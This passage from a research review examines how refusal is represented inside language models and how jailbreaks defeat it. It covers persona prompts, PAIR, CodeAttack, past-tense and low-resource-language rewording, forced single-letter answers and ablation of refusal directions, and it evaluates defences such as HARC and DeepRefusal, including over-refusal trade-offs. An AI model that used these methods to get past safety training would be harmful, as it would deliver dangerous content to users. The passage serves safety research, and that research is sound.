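In the Llama and Qwen models, the role-play versions also left out a short system message that told the model to be a helpful assistant, which could account for some of the change. Gemma's template doesn't accept system messages, so its two conditions differed only in the role-play. In Gemma, $\rho$ was 0.80 at the request and 0.11 just before the answer, so the missing system message is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

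Chowdhury and colleagues then added the missing difference back at the tokens before the answer. At the best settings, the models refused all the requests again. When they removed the direction from plain harmful requests, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. They built and tested these edits on the same requests, so the extreme figures are probably too favourable.

Their later experiments used separate requests for testing. In one, they shifted the stream to undo the average effect of adding a fictional scenario. This reduced harmful answers by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model, but also raised refusals of the matched harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

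In Llama-3.1-8B, much of the scenario's effect passed through three attention heads in layer 15. When Chowdhury and colleagues replaced those heads' outputs with the outputs from a run without the scenario, the rate of harmful answers fell by 56.2 points. Replacing random groups of heads had no comparable effect. The result fits the earlier finding that a suffix diverts attention heads, and it adds a causal test, which that finding lacked. It doesn't establish that the heads act through the refusal direction, because the replacement changes their whole output, not only the part along that direction.

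### A kind of prompt that leaves refusal active

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a case where jailbreak prompts lowered the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal. Both should fall if the decision to refuse depends on registering harm. They measured the two signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for three types of successful jailbreak prompt. DAN prompts ask the model to play an unrestricted persona. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task.

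| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The results for DAN match the thin-control prediction and the role-play study's findings. CodeAttack prompts closely resembled harmless ones on both measures, so the model seems not to have detected the harm. The loss of the harmfulness signal in some rare languages may be a similar failure.

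Chua and colleagues list among their contributions the finding that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their PAIR results contradict this. Coalson and Hong did find that PAIR prompts lowered the refusal signal. Both results could be right, because a signal can be weaker than usual for a harmful request and still be active. The two papers also measured the signal differently. Coalson and Hong compared PAIR with plain harmful requests and averaged over all layers, whereas Chua and colleagues' main measurements come from layer 27 of Llama's 32.

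PAIR prompts might therefore succeed because something outweighs an active refusal signal, but Chua and colleagues did not raise or lower the signal to test this. The direction they measured may also have little effect on the answer at such a late layer, since interventions in other experiments on Llama worked best near the middle of the network. Either way, a high reading on the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

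Chua and colleagues also looked for signs of harm in the first 32 tokens of the answers. With DAN and PAIR prompts, both signals were strong again during the answer. With CodeAttack they were weaker, but still above those for harmless answers. This agrees with earlier evidence that harm becomes easier to detect as a harmful answer continues. However, the researchers measured each type of answer at the token where its signal peaked, which may exaggerate the recovery.

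### Training both signals to rise together

If jailbreak prompts succeed by separating harmfulness from refusal, training could try to tie the two together. HARC does this by fine-tuning a small set of added weights. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine with the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine with the refusal direction at the end of the template. For a harmful prompt, training minimizes

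$$\max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is a target value. With $m$ = 0.5, for example, a prompt with cosines of 0.6 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalizes any positive cosine. HARC applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, using separate directions computed there. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

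Chua and colleagues apply the rule in only two to four layers, where harmfulness and refusal are most distinct, and recompute the directions every 200 steps because training changes them. Each term in the loss raises its own cosine separately, so nothing in the loss makes one signal respond to the other. Some coupling still emerged, since after training the two directions were more alike in the trained layers and the layers after them.

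The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model refused. The average covers PAIR, CodeAttack and two other attacks.

| Model and training | PAIR | CodeAttack | Average of four attacks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 47.0% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Supervised refusals | 4.7% | 45.5% | 15.7% | 23.9% |
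| DPO | 3.5% | 15.7% | 6.7% | 48.8% |
| HARC | 6.0% | 29.0% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 74.8% | 41.7% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Supervised refusals | 15.7% | 50.5% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| DPO | 34.5% | 39.7% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| HARC | 14.0% | 34.0% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC greatly reduced attack success without making the models refuse more harmless prompts, and their average scores on general ability tests barely changed. It worked least well on CodeAttack, as the two-signal account would predict, because CodeAttack prompts activate neither signal and give the training little to strengthen. Even so, DPO cut CodeAttack's success on Llama by more than half, but it also made the model refuse nearly half of XSTest's harmless prompts.

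The supervised version used the same training data as HARC, so Chua and colleagues attribute the gap between them to coupling. But the supervised version also lacked the term that preserves answers to harmless prompts, which could explain much of HARC's lower over-refusal. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid HARC, and Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the method.

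### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

So far, we have assumed that each model has only one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others, using gradient descent rather than averaging activations. They looked for a vector that should make the model refuse harmless requests when added. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

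They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. A cone contains every mixture of a set of perpendicular basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ in non-negative amounts:

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. It excludes negative amounts of either vector because they could weaken refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues aimed to train each cone so that every vector in it had the same two effects on refusal. They sampled 256 vectors from each cone and found working cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest vectors did worse as the cones gained dimensions, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

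Two perpendicular directions may still belong to one mechanism. Ablating a direction $v$ doesn't immediately change the component along a perpendicular direction $r$, but later layers may use $v$ to compute what they write along $r$. Suppose the components along $r$ and $v$ are 1 and 3, and the next MLP adds 2 along $r$ whenever the component along $v$ exceeds 2. The component along $r$ normally rises to 3, but it stays at 1 if a researcher ablates $v$. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in real models, where ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

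They therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Let $h^{(l)}$ be the stream at layer $l$ in a normal run, and $h^{(l)}_{-v}$ the stream at that layer when $v$ is ablated throughout. Two directions $r$ and $v$ are independent if, at every layer,

$$\cos(h^{(l)}, r) = \cos(h^{(l)}_{-v}, r) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(h^{(l)}, v) = \cos(h^{(l)}_{-r}, v)$$

They added a penalty for violating these equations and found several directions that influenced refusal but barely affected one another. Ablating each new direction produced fewer harmful answers than ablating the previous one, but more than ablating a random vector. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating several directions together worked better, and ablating four or more outperformed ablating the usual difference-in-means direction.

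These results make a strict single-direction account hard to defend, but they don't establish that the model normally uses every direction found. Gradient descent can find any vector that has the desired effects, and all the searches used the same target answers. To check whether prompts can affect one of the independent directions, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized suffixes partly to suppress it. The suffixes suppressed it and got harmful answers 36% of the time. This shows that prompts can affect that direction, but not that ordinary jailbreak prompts do.

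The perpendicular basis may also be misleading. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) argues that forcing directions to be perpendicular makes them look like separate concepts, and that refusal may instead occupy a structured region containing many closely related directions. A prompt that lowered the activation along one of these would probably lower it along nearby directions too.

### One control for many kinds of refusal

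Joad and colleagues computed 11 refusal directions, and the cosines between them, typically 0.4 to 0.6, fit this picture of related directions. If each direction were the sum of a part shared by all 11 and a part unrelated to the others, a cosine of 0.5 would mean that the shared part made up half of each direction's squared length.

Steering along almost any of these directions made the models refuse more without making them better at choosing what to refuse. Most refusal rates rose to nearly 100%, which leaves little room for differences to appear, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower steering strengths. One clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B-Chat, which left refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests near their starting level of 50%.

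The choice of direction did change how the models refused. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it isn't human, while steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small set of features shared by all 11 kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds. Steering along any of the directions probably activates the shared features.

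Ablating the safety direction had a less uniform effect. It largely eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in four non-safety categories, such as incomplete requests and those beyond the model's abilities. Those refusals must depend partly on something else. On a set that mixed all 11 categories, ablating the general safety direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the result for harmful requests, unless the mixed set contained few safety refusals.

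Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled the comparison more tightly in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by writing 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something the model couldn't know, one asked for something unsafe, and the other two were close variants that it could answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

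But the two kinds of refusal differ. A classifier trained to recognize safety refusals was also 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues interpret this as a shared decision to refuse, with later layers specifying the reason. A prompt that suppresses the shared decision could therefore stop many kinds of refusal, while one that only hides a request's harmfulness might not stop refusals for lack of knowledge.

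### Backups or extra points of failure

Having several refusal directions could make a model harder or easier to jailbreak than having one. Suppose a jailbreak prompt has an independent 20% chance of suppressing each direction. If the model has only one, the prompt succeeds 20% of the time. If it has three and any one is enough for a refusal, the prompt must suppress all three and succeeds 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If the model needs all three to refuse, suppressing any one is enough, and the prompt succeeds about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

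The directions in a cone look more like extra points of failure than effective backups, because ablating one basis vector stops many refusals even though it doesn't directly change the others. Coalson and Hong reached the same conclusion from four models in which ablating the usual refusal direction made harmful answers much more common. They argue that any redundancy in the models doesn't work as a backup, and they went on to train models to refuse while their refusal directions were ablated. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reviews the dispute and points out that finding several directions doesn't show that someone must remove several to stop refusals.

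The independent directions in Gemma-2-2B behave more like contributions to a total. Suppose four directions each contribute 1 and the model refuses when the total exceeds 2.5. Removing one leaves 3, so the model still refuses, but removing two leaves 2 and it answers. If a request's total starts closer to the threshold, removing one direction is enough. Across requests with different starting totals, harmful answers would increase steadily as more directions were removed, which is what Wollschläger and colleagues found.

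Some evidence also points to real backups for the refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from three Llama-2 chat models, attacks succeeded 61% to 80% of the time without the default system prompt but only 4% to 23% with it. Something else in those models could still prevent harmful answers, at least when the system prompt was present. The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models in the same test. Joad and colleagues also cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on refusal features that stay inactive until other features are suppressed, as a backup would.

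*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) shows a different kind of redundancy. It used two methods to select the 1% of neurons most relevant to refusal. The two selections shared only 3% to 6% of their combined neurons, yet either was enough to make a model refuse. Many different edits can evidently create refusals, but that doesn't mean a finished model has many backup mechanisms.

Even real backup refusal directions would help only if a single prompt couldn't disable them all. The 0.8% figure assumes that they fail independently, which they wouldn't if they all relied on the same harmfulness signal. A suffix or persona that stops the signal from activating one direction might still let it activate another. But a disguised request that never triggers the signal could leave all of them inactive.

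## Refusal in unfamiliar languages and answer formats

A request in a language that safety training barely covered could get past refusal without the deliberate disguise of a jailbreak prompt. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) called this kind of failure mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to understand requests in forms that it never learned to refuse.

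Wei and colleagues tested the idea with 32 harmful requests in an encoding that makes text look like random characters, and sorted the answers by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear ones. When GPT-4 also had to answer in the encoding, it gave on-topic answers to 34% of the requests, compared with 3% in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't read the encoding, and 91% of its answers were unclear. Evidently, a model has to understand a format before it can give harmful answers in it. The researchers therefore expected that making models larger would not solve the problem and might make it worse.

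The unfamiliar input alone did not cause most of this failure, and the form of the answer mattered too. When the request was encoded but the answer was plain, GPT-4 still refused 88% of the time and answered only 9% of the requests, or 3 requests compared with 1 when they were not encoded. Wei and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data, so they couldn't check which forms safety training had covered.

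### Questions about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, made a much smaller change by having GPT-3.5 reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 tries for each. With GPT-4 as the judge, attack success rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3-8B. Repeated tries account for some of the rise, but a single rewording succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. With a judge that required specific harmful details, the attack success rate for GPT-4o after 20 tries was 65%.

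Fine-tuning a model to refuse past-tense requests can stop the attack, which is good evidence that the attack worked because the original refusal training didn't cover them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, attack success fell from 74% to zero, but over-refusal rose from 3% to 22%. With 2% refusals, over-refusal was only 6%, but attacks still succeeded 24% of the time.

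A model can recognize harm even in requests that its refusal training covers poorly. Putting requests in the past tense also worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini (84%) and o1-preview (78%). These models often acknowledged in their reasoning summaries that a request might be harmful, then answered it anyway because it was about history.

The effect persisted in models from late 2025. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 requests about crimes familiar in West Africa, such as local fraud schemes, and had native speakers write versions in Hausa. The table shows the percentage of answers, one per request, that an automated judge labelled unsafe.

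| Model | English, present | English, past | Hausa, present | Hausa, past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60.0% | 85.0% | 51.7% | 78.3% |

The rates are high even in the present tense, partly because the set includes milder requests, such as how to cheat in an exam. The past tense raised them further for every model in both languages. Hausa clearly raised the rate only for GPT-5.1 in the present tense. The other two models were slightly safer in Hausa, though differences of 7 or 8 points could be chance with 60 requests. Said and Sani suggest that Claude refuses more when it is less certain what a request means, but they did not test this.

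Developers may also protect against one form of a request but not similar ones. *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (Hajizadeh, 2026) found that GPT-5 models refused requests framed as questions about past events, which GPT-4o models often answered, but that this protection did not extend to a variation on that framing.

### Eighteen languages in four tiers

*Minionese*, a benchmark from July 2026, tests languages more systematically. It contains 385 harmful requests, each paired with a similarly worded harmless one, in 18 languages sorted into tiers by how much training data exists for them. It alters the requests in four ways: plain translation, mixing languages, changing the script, and translating back and forth. Three models answered with greedy decoding. The table shows the share of combinations of language and alteration in which each model mostly refused the harmful requests.

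| Tier | Languages | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili | 31% | 50% | 31% |

Tiers 2 and 3 have only 16 combinations each, so the sharp drop between them reflects six or seven combinations per model. Tier 4 contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. With plain translation into these languages, average attack success was close to 80% for Llama, compared with about 8% in tier 1. It was about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya, a model built for multilingual use.

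These rates count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success. The researchers discarded answers that were very short or in the wrong language, but did not check whether the rest were harmful or made sense. Invalid answers can make up most of such a rate. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B had an attack success rate of 94.9% in Swahili, counting both harmful and invalid answers. After extra safety training, the rate was 63.8%, with 57.1 points from invalid answers and only 6.7 from harmful ones.

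Qin and colleagues found this problem only in Qwen models answering in Swahili. For other models and languages, most of the counted answers were harmful. So the 96% that *Minionese* reports for Qwen2.5 in Swahili may mostly reflect the model's poor Swahili, but Llama's weakness in less common languages is probably real.

Another result suggests a separate measurement problem. The success rate of attacks on Qwen fell from 75% in plain Yoruba to 0% when the text was converted to Latin letters. The researchers attribute such reversals to the script, but Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so the conversion should do little more than remove accents.

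### Whether the harm signal collapses

To find out where refusal fails, the researchers trained probes on each model's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in each language. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.85 for languages in tiers 1 to 3, but it fell close to chance in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. The researchers also computed a refusal direction from English prompts and measured how strongly prompts in other languages activated it.

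From these measurements, they inferred two kinds of failure. In tier 3, the model represents the harm but doesn't activate the refusal direction enough to refuse. In the lowest tier, the representation of harm collapses before it can reach the refusal direction, so the refusal control gets no input, though it still works. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), an earlier paper they cite, supports the claim that the control still works, because it found that a direction computed from English worked almost perfectly in other languages.

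The two failures would need different repairs. Suppose a model refuses when the component along its refusal direction exceeds 1. In a tier 3 language, harmful requests might average 0.6 and harmless ones 0.2. Doubling the component raises these averages to 1.2 and 0.4, so the model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. In a tier 4 language, both averages might be 0.2. No multiplier can separate them then, and adding a constant large enough to cause refusals would make the model refuse both kinds of request.

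Along the best refusal direction, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts fell from 9.7 in English to 5.3 in other languages for Qwen, from 6.1 to 3.8 for Aya, and from 2.8 to 0.75 for Llama. In tier 4 it was near zero for all three models. Four more perpendicular directions added almost no separation outside English, so the researchers call refusal across languages effectively one-dimensional. But they fitted these directions to stored activations and did not steer or ablate them, so the result shows how many directions separate the prompts, not how many control refusal.

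The evidence that the harm signal collapses is weaker, because the researchers took their main measurements at the last token before the answer, while Zhao and colleagues read the harm signal at the end of the instruction. If a model answers almost every Yoruba prompt, harmful and harmless prompts could look alike at the last token even if the model had distinguished them earlier. This could also explain why the probes failed in late layers.

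One comparison in *Minionese* measured the harm signal at the end of the instruction. If refusals failed for lack of that signal, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The correlation between the two was positive in Qwen (0.53) but negative in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68). The researchers also classified the failures, attributing most to both signals being weak and only a few, all in tier 4, to a weak harm signal alone.

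They also found that the probes' directions for harm in tier 4 languages were almost perpendicular to the English one, at 85 to 90 degrees, compared with 40 to 65 degrees in tier 1. Unrelated directions are also almost perpendicular, so this could mean that the model represents harm differently in those languages or that the probes found only noise. A better test would be to restore the harm signal at the end of a Yoruba request and check whether the model then refuses.

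### When the answer must be a single letter

An unusual answer format can prevent refusals even when the question is in plain English. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, compared multiple-choice and open versions of 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Across several sampled answers to each open question, Llama-3.1-8B refused 10.1% of the time and Qwen3-8B 1.3%. In the multiple-choice version, both models almost always gave a letter, even on questions they usually refused in open form. Llama also chose the right letter about as often on those questions as on ones it never refused.

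The drop in refusals came from the instruction to reply with only a letter, not from the list of options. The test used 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, and measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", its usual refusal opening. That probability was about 0.5 with the question and options alone, and between 0.34 and 0.52 when a sentence told Llama to choose one option. It fell to about 0.05 when Llama was told to reply with only a letter, in each of three wordings.

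The refusal direction was also much less active when questions were in multiple-choice form. At layer 11 of Llama's 32, questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity with the direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones 0.34. As with jailbreak prompts, part of the drop could come from the options and instructions adding activity in other directions. Qwen's values followed the same order, but they were all near zero and the sample was small.

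Epifantsev and colleagues explain the result by proposing that the model reaches a letter by a fast route before a refusal can form. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while in open questions the refusal opening became more likely gradually from about layer 11. To test whether picking a letter suppresses refusal, they ablated the ten attention heads that most raised the scores of the four letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I", the start of a refusal, rose from below 0.01 to 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect.

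This is weak evidence that refusal came back. Removing heads that raise the letters' scores makes every other token more probable, including "I". Epifantsev and colleagues tracked only the letters and "I", so they can't tell whether refusal returned or "I" rose along with every other token. Checking whether an unrelated word such as "The" rose as much would help distinguish the two. The ablated heads are also in layers 24 to 31, so they can't have caused the low activity at layer 11. In Qwen, ablation hardly changed the choice of letter, and "I" did not become more likely.

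Llama probably still represents these questions as harmful, because only the instruction about the answer changed. But Epifantsev and colleagues did not measure a separate harmfulness direction, so that representation may have weakened too. A letter also gives less information than a written explanation, so answering with a letter isn't always a safety failure. The problem is more serious when every option is harmful, and *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) found that forcing such a choice led to more harmful answers across 14 models.

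Telling a model to answer with a single letter makes a refusal unlikely, and software that restricts which outputs are allowed can make one impossible. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) found that restricting output to code greatly increased harmful answers, and attributed this to safety training that teaches refusal almost only in ordinary language.

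### Whether the training method matters

Mismatched generalization can arise from supervised fine-tuning as well as preference tuning, since supervised examples can leave the same gaps. In the most direct comparison of these methods, Qin and colleagues gave chat models further safety training in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in ten languages. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO, ORPO, rDPO (a version of DPO that allows for mislabelled pairs) and KTO (which learns from single answers labelled good or bad).

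Qin and colleagues also tested two methods designed for many languages. The first, *MPO* (2025), is a preference method that tries to make the model favour safe answers in other languages by as wide a margin as in English. The second is their own method, self-distillation. A copy of the model is given the English version of each request and reasons about it in English. The model in training is given only the foreign-language version and learns to match the copy's answers.

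The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in languages that this extra training did not cover. The first column is the average for four of these languages, and the last column is the score on a multilingual test of general knowledge.

| Extra training | Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai | Javanese | Swahili | Swahili, second test set | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
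| None | 16.1% | 39.4% | 69.5% | 65.2% | 48.2% |
| Supervised | 2.9% | 6.3% | 50.8% | 33.6% | 17.7% |
| DPO | 2.9% | 6.7% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 41.5% |
| rDPO | 2.3% | 10.8% | 29.5% | 28.4% | 22.9% |
| KTO | 2.5% | 5.4% | 43.8% | 37.2% | 33.8% |
| ORPO | 4.4% | 1.3% | 77.5% | 72.8% | 34.9% |
| MPO | 8.8% | 22.2% | 14.9% | 11.8% | 47.9% |
| Self-distillation | 1.5% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 48.2% |

Every method also worked in the four languages in the first column. Results in Swahili varied much more, but preference methods did not do consistently worse than supervised fine-tuning. ORPO left the model slightly less safe in Swahili than before, although it had given the lowest attack success on WildJailbreak in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. A method's success on English jailbreak prompts may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it works in another language.

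Supervised fine-tuning, rDPO and KTO, the standard methods that lowered attack success in Swahili on both test sets, also did the most damage to general knowledge. After supervised fine-tuning and rDPO, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. The lower attack success may partly reflect this damage.

MPO is stronger evidence that preference tuning can work in unfamiliar languages. It cut attack success in Swahili by more than three-quarters, with almost no loss of general knowledge. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), also reports that MPO consistently outperforms DPO across languages. The quality of the training examples can evidently matter as much as the method. In another case the review describes, training on a stronger model's answers raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points because some of those answers were ambiguous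 refusals.

Self-distillation did best in Swahili, without any Swahili training data. Training in Arabic and Bengali would probably not have helped so much if Llama had been unable to recognize harm in Swahili. More likely, the model could recognize the harm but didn't refuse. This fits the finding in *Minionese* that probes could still detect harm in tier 3, which includes Swahili. However, Qin and colleagues did not examine the model's internals, and their main tests don't measure over-refusal.

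*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO on inputs that split into tokens in unusual ways, using the same amount of training data for both. Supervised fine-tuning gave lower attack success in all four models, but those models refused 13.6% to 66.8% of harmless requests, compared with 3.6% to 10.8% after DPO. In most of these models, supervised fine-tuning seems to have reduced attack success largely by making refusal more common in general. The exception was Qwen3, where it reduced attack success to 7.5% while the model refused 13.6% of harmless requests.

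All of Qin and colleagues' models had already been through chat training, so their comparison can't show whether preference tuning created the original gap between languages. Someone could test this by training one base model only on supervised refusals and another only on preference pairs, using the same requests for both, and then measuring the harm and refusal signals in languages neither model had seen.

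The closest evidence on answer formats comes from multiple-choice questions in which every option was wrong. Góral and colleagues (2025), cited by Epifantsev and colleagues, found that tuned models usually picked an option anyway, while base models declined more readily. This suggests that chat training makes models more likely to follow the format, but it doesn't show whether supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning is responsible.

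## Models trained to refuse without their refusal direction

If refusals fail because they depend on one direction, a model that has learned to refuse without that direction should fail less often. Several teams have built such models as defences, and their results are also a test of the thin-control account. Other researchers have instead strengthened the direction, which also makes attacks succeed less often.

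### Refusing while the direction is missing

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, first tested whether jailbreak prompts work by changing a model's activations along the refusal direction. They took successful prompts from four kinds of attack on three chat models, and reset the activations' component along that direction to its average for harmful requests without a jailbreak. This stopped nearly all the attacks. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because adding the direction also makes models refuse harmless requests. Coalson and Hong later ran a control on a Gemma model, using a way of disguising requests that got past it 82% of the time. Restoring the direction cut the rate to zero, while a random vector of the same length left it at 80%, so not every change of that size brings refusals back.

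Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with helpful answers. For a random share of the harmful requests, they removed the refusal direction at every layer, so the models had to learn to refuse without it. They recalculated the direction every four steps because training changes it. They removed the direction only during training, not when running the finished models.

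The table gives each model's attack success rate when untreated, after training on refusals with the refusal direction left in place, and after training on the same refusals with it removed. In the last column, the tester ablates the direction.

| Model | Adversarial suffix | PAIR | Direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.1%, 28.3%, 13.3% | 29.9%, 29.1%, 11.5% | 53.3%, 50.8%, 10.4% |
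| Mistral-7B | 63.5%, 57.5%, 16.6% | 69.7%, 43.4%, 21.8% | 85.6%, 70.0%, 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 61.4%, 54.7%, 11.6% | 38.4%, 29.5%, 8.8% | 92.8%, 44.2%, 18.8% |

Extra refusal training alone did little against suffixes, so most of that gain came from removing the refusal direction. Over-refusal hardly changed in Llama and Gemma and rose by 4 points in Mistral, with or without the removal. The suffixes that still worked on Llama often made it switch to Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues calculated the direction from ordinary English instructions and suggest using more varied ones.

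### Random removal in DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced a variant called DeepRefusal in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They chose the refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues did and then held it fixed, because a direction recalculated during training was unstable and often failed to control refusals reliably.

During training, the stream at layer $l$ and token position $t$ becomes

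$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(h_{l,t}\cdot r)\,r$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. With $p = 0.5$, the setting Xie and colleagues preferred, the direction disappears from a quarter of all combinations of layer and position. The model therefore has to rebuild a refusal that it has partly lost. The training data also includes refusals that follow 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, as in the deeper token training of Qi and colleagues.

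The tests covered plain requests, hand-written jailbreak templates, CodeAttack, adversarial suffixes, harmful openings and ablation of the refusal direction. On Llama-3-8B, the attacks succeeded between 7% and 92.5% of the time before DeepRefusal and at most 2% of the time after it.

Xie and colleagues also trained versions of Llama-3-8B with only one of the two ingredients, which makes it possible to separate their effects.

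| Training | CodeAttack | Adversarial suffix | Direction ablated | Harmful opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 58.8% | 62.0% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Late refusals only | 46.7% | 50.0% | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| Direction removal only | 5.2% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Both | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Dependence on one direction and dependence on the opening words are evidently separate weaknesses, because fixing either one barely changed the other. The results in the suffix column are hard to square with the simplest thin-control account. Arditi and colleagues' suffix suppressed the refusal direction, yet suffixes still worked half the time on a model that could refuse without that direction. Suffixes may exploit whichever weakness remains, though these figures come from at most 100 requests.

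In the HARC measurements, CodeAttack prompts activated neither the harmfulness direction nor the refusal direction, so there seemed to be no signal that training could use. Llama-3 learned to refuse them anyway, perhaps by using signs of harm that those two directions miss. Mistral mostly did not, and CodeAttack still succeeded against it 73.5% of the time.

Varying $p$ while keeping the late refusals gives a cleaner test of the removal itself:

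| $p$ | CodeAttack | Adversarial suffix | New direction ablated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 34.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 22.0% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

As $p$ rose to 0.3, CodeAttack almost stopped working while over-refusal rose by only 3.5 points, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain the gain. But at $p = 0.3$, ablating a direction calculated from the trained model produced harmful answers 73.5% of the time, so refusal still depended on one direction. Removal training may therefore work partly by making the refusal signal stronger or more reliable, and its success only partly supports the idea that dependence on one direction was the problem.

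DeepRefusal lowered Llama-3's general knowledge score from 63.8% to 63.6% and its school mathematics score by about 3 points. Its score for conversation quality, out of 10, fell from 6.9 to 5.9. Ordinary refusal training alone lowered that score to 6.3, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning rather than from removing the refusal direction. Over-refusal ranged from 8.5% to 30.5% across four models, but Xie and colleagues give no figures for the untreated models, so DeepRefusal's effect on over-refusal is unknown.

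The training also carried over to languages that weren't in the training data. On requests in Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, the attack success rate against Llama-3 fell from 20–29% to below 1%. The test didn't measure whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests in those languages.

### What other teams found

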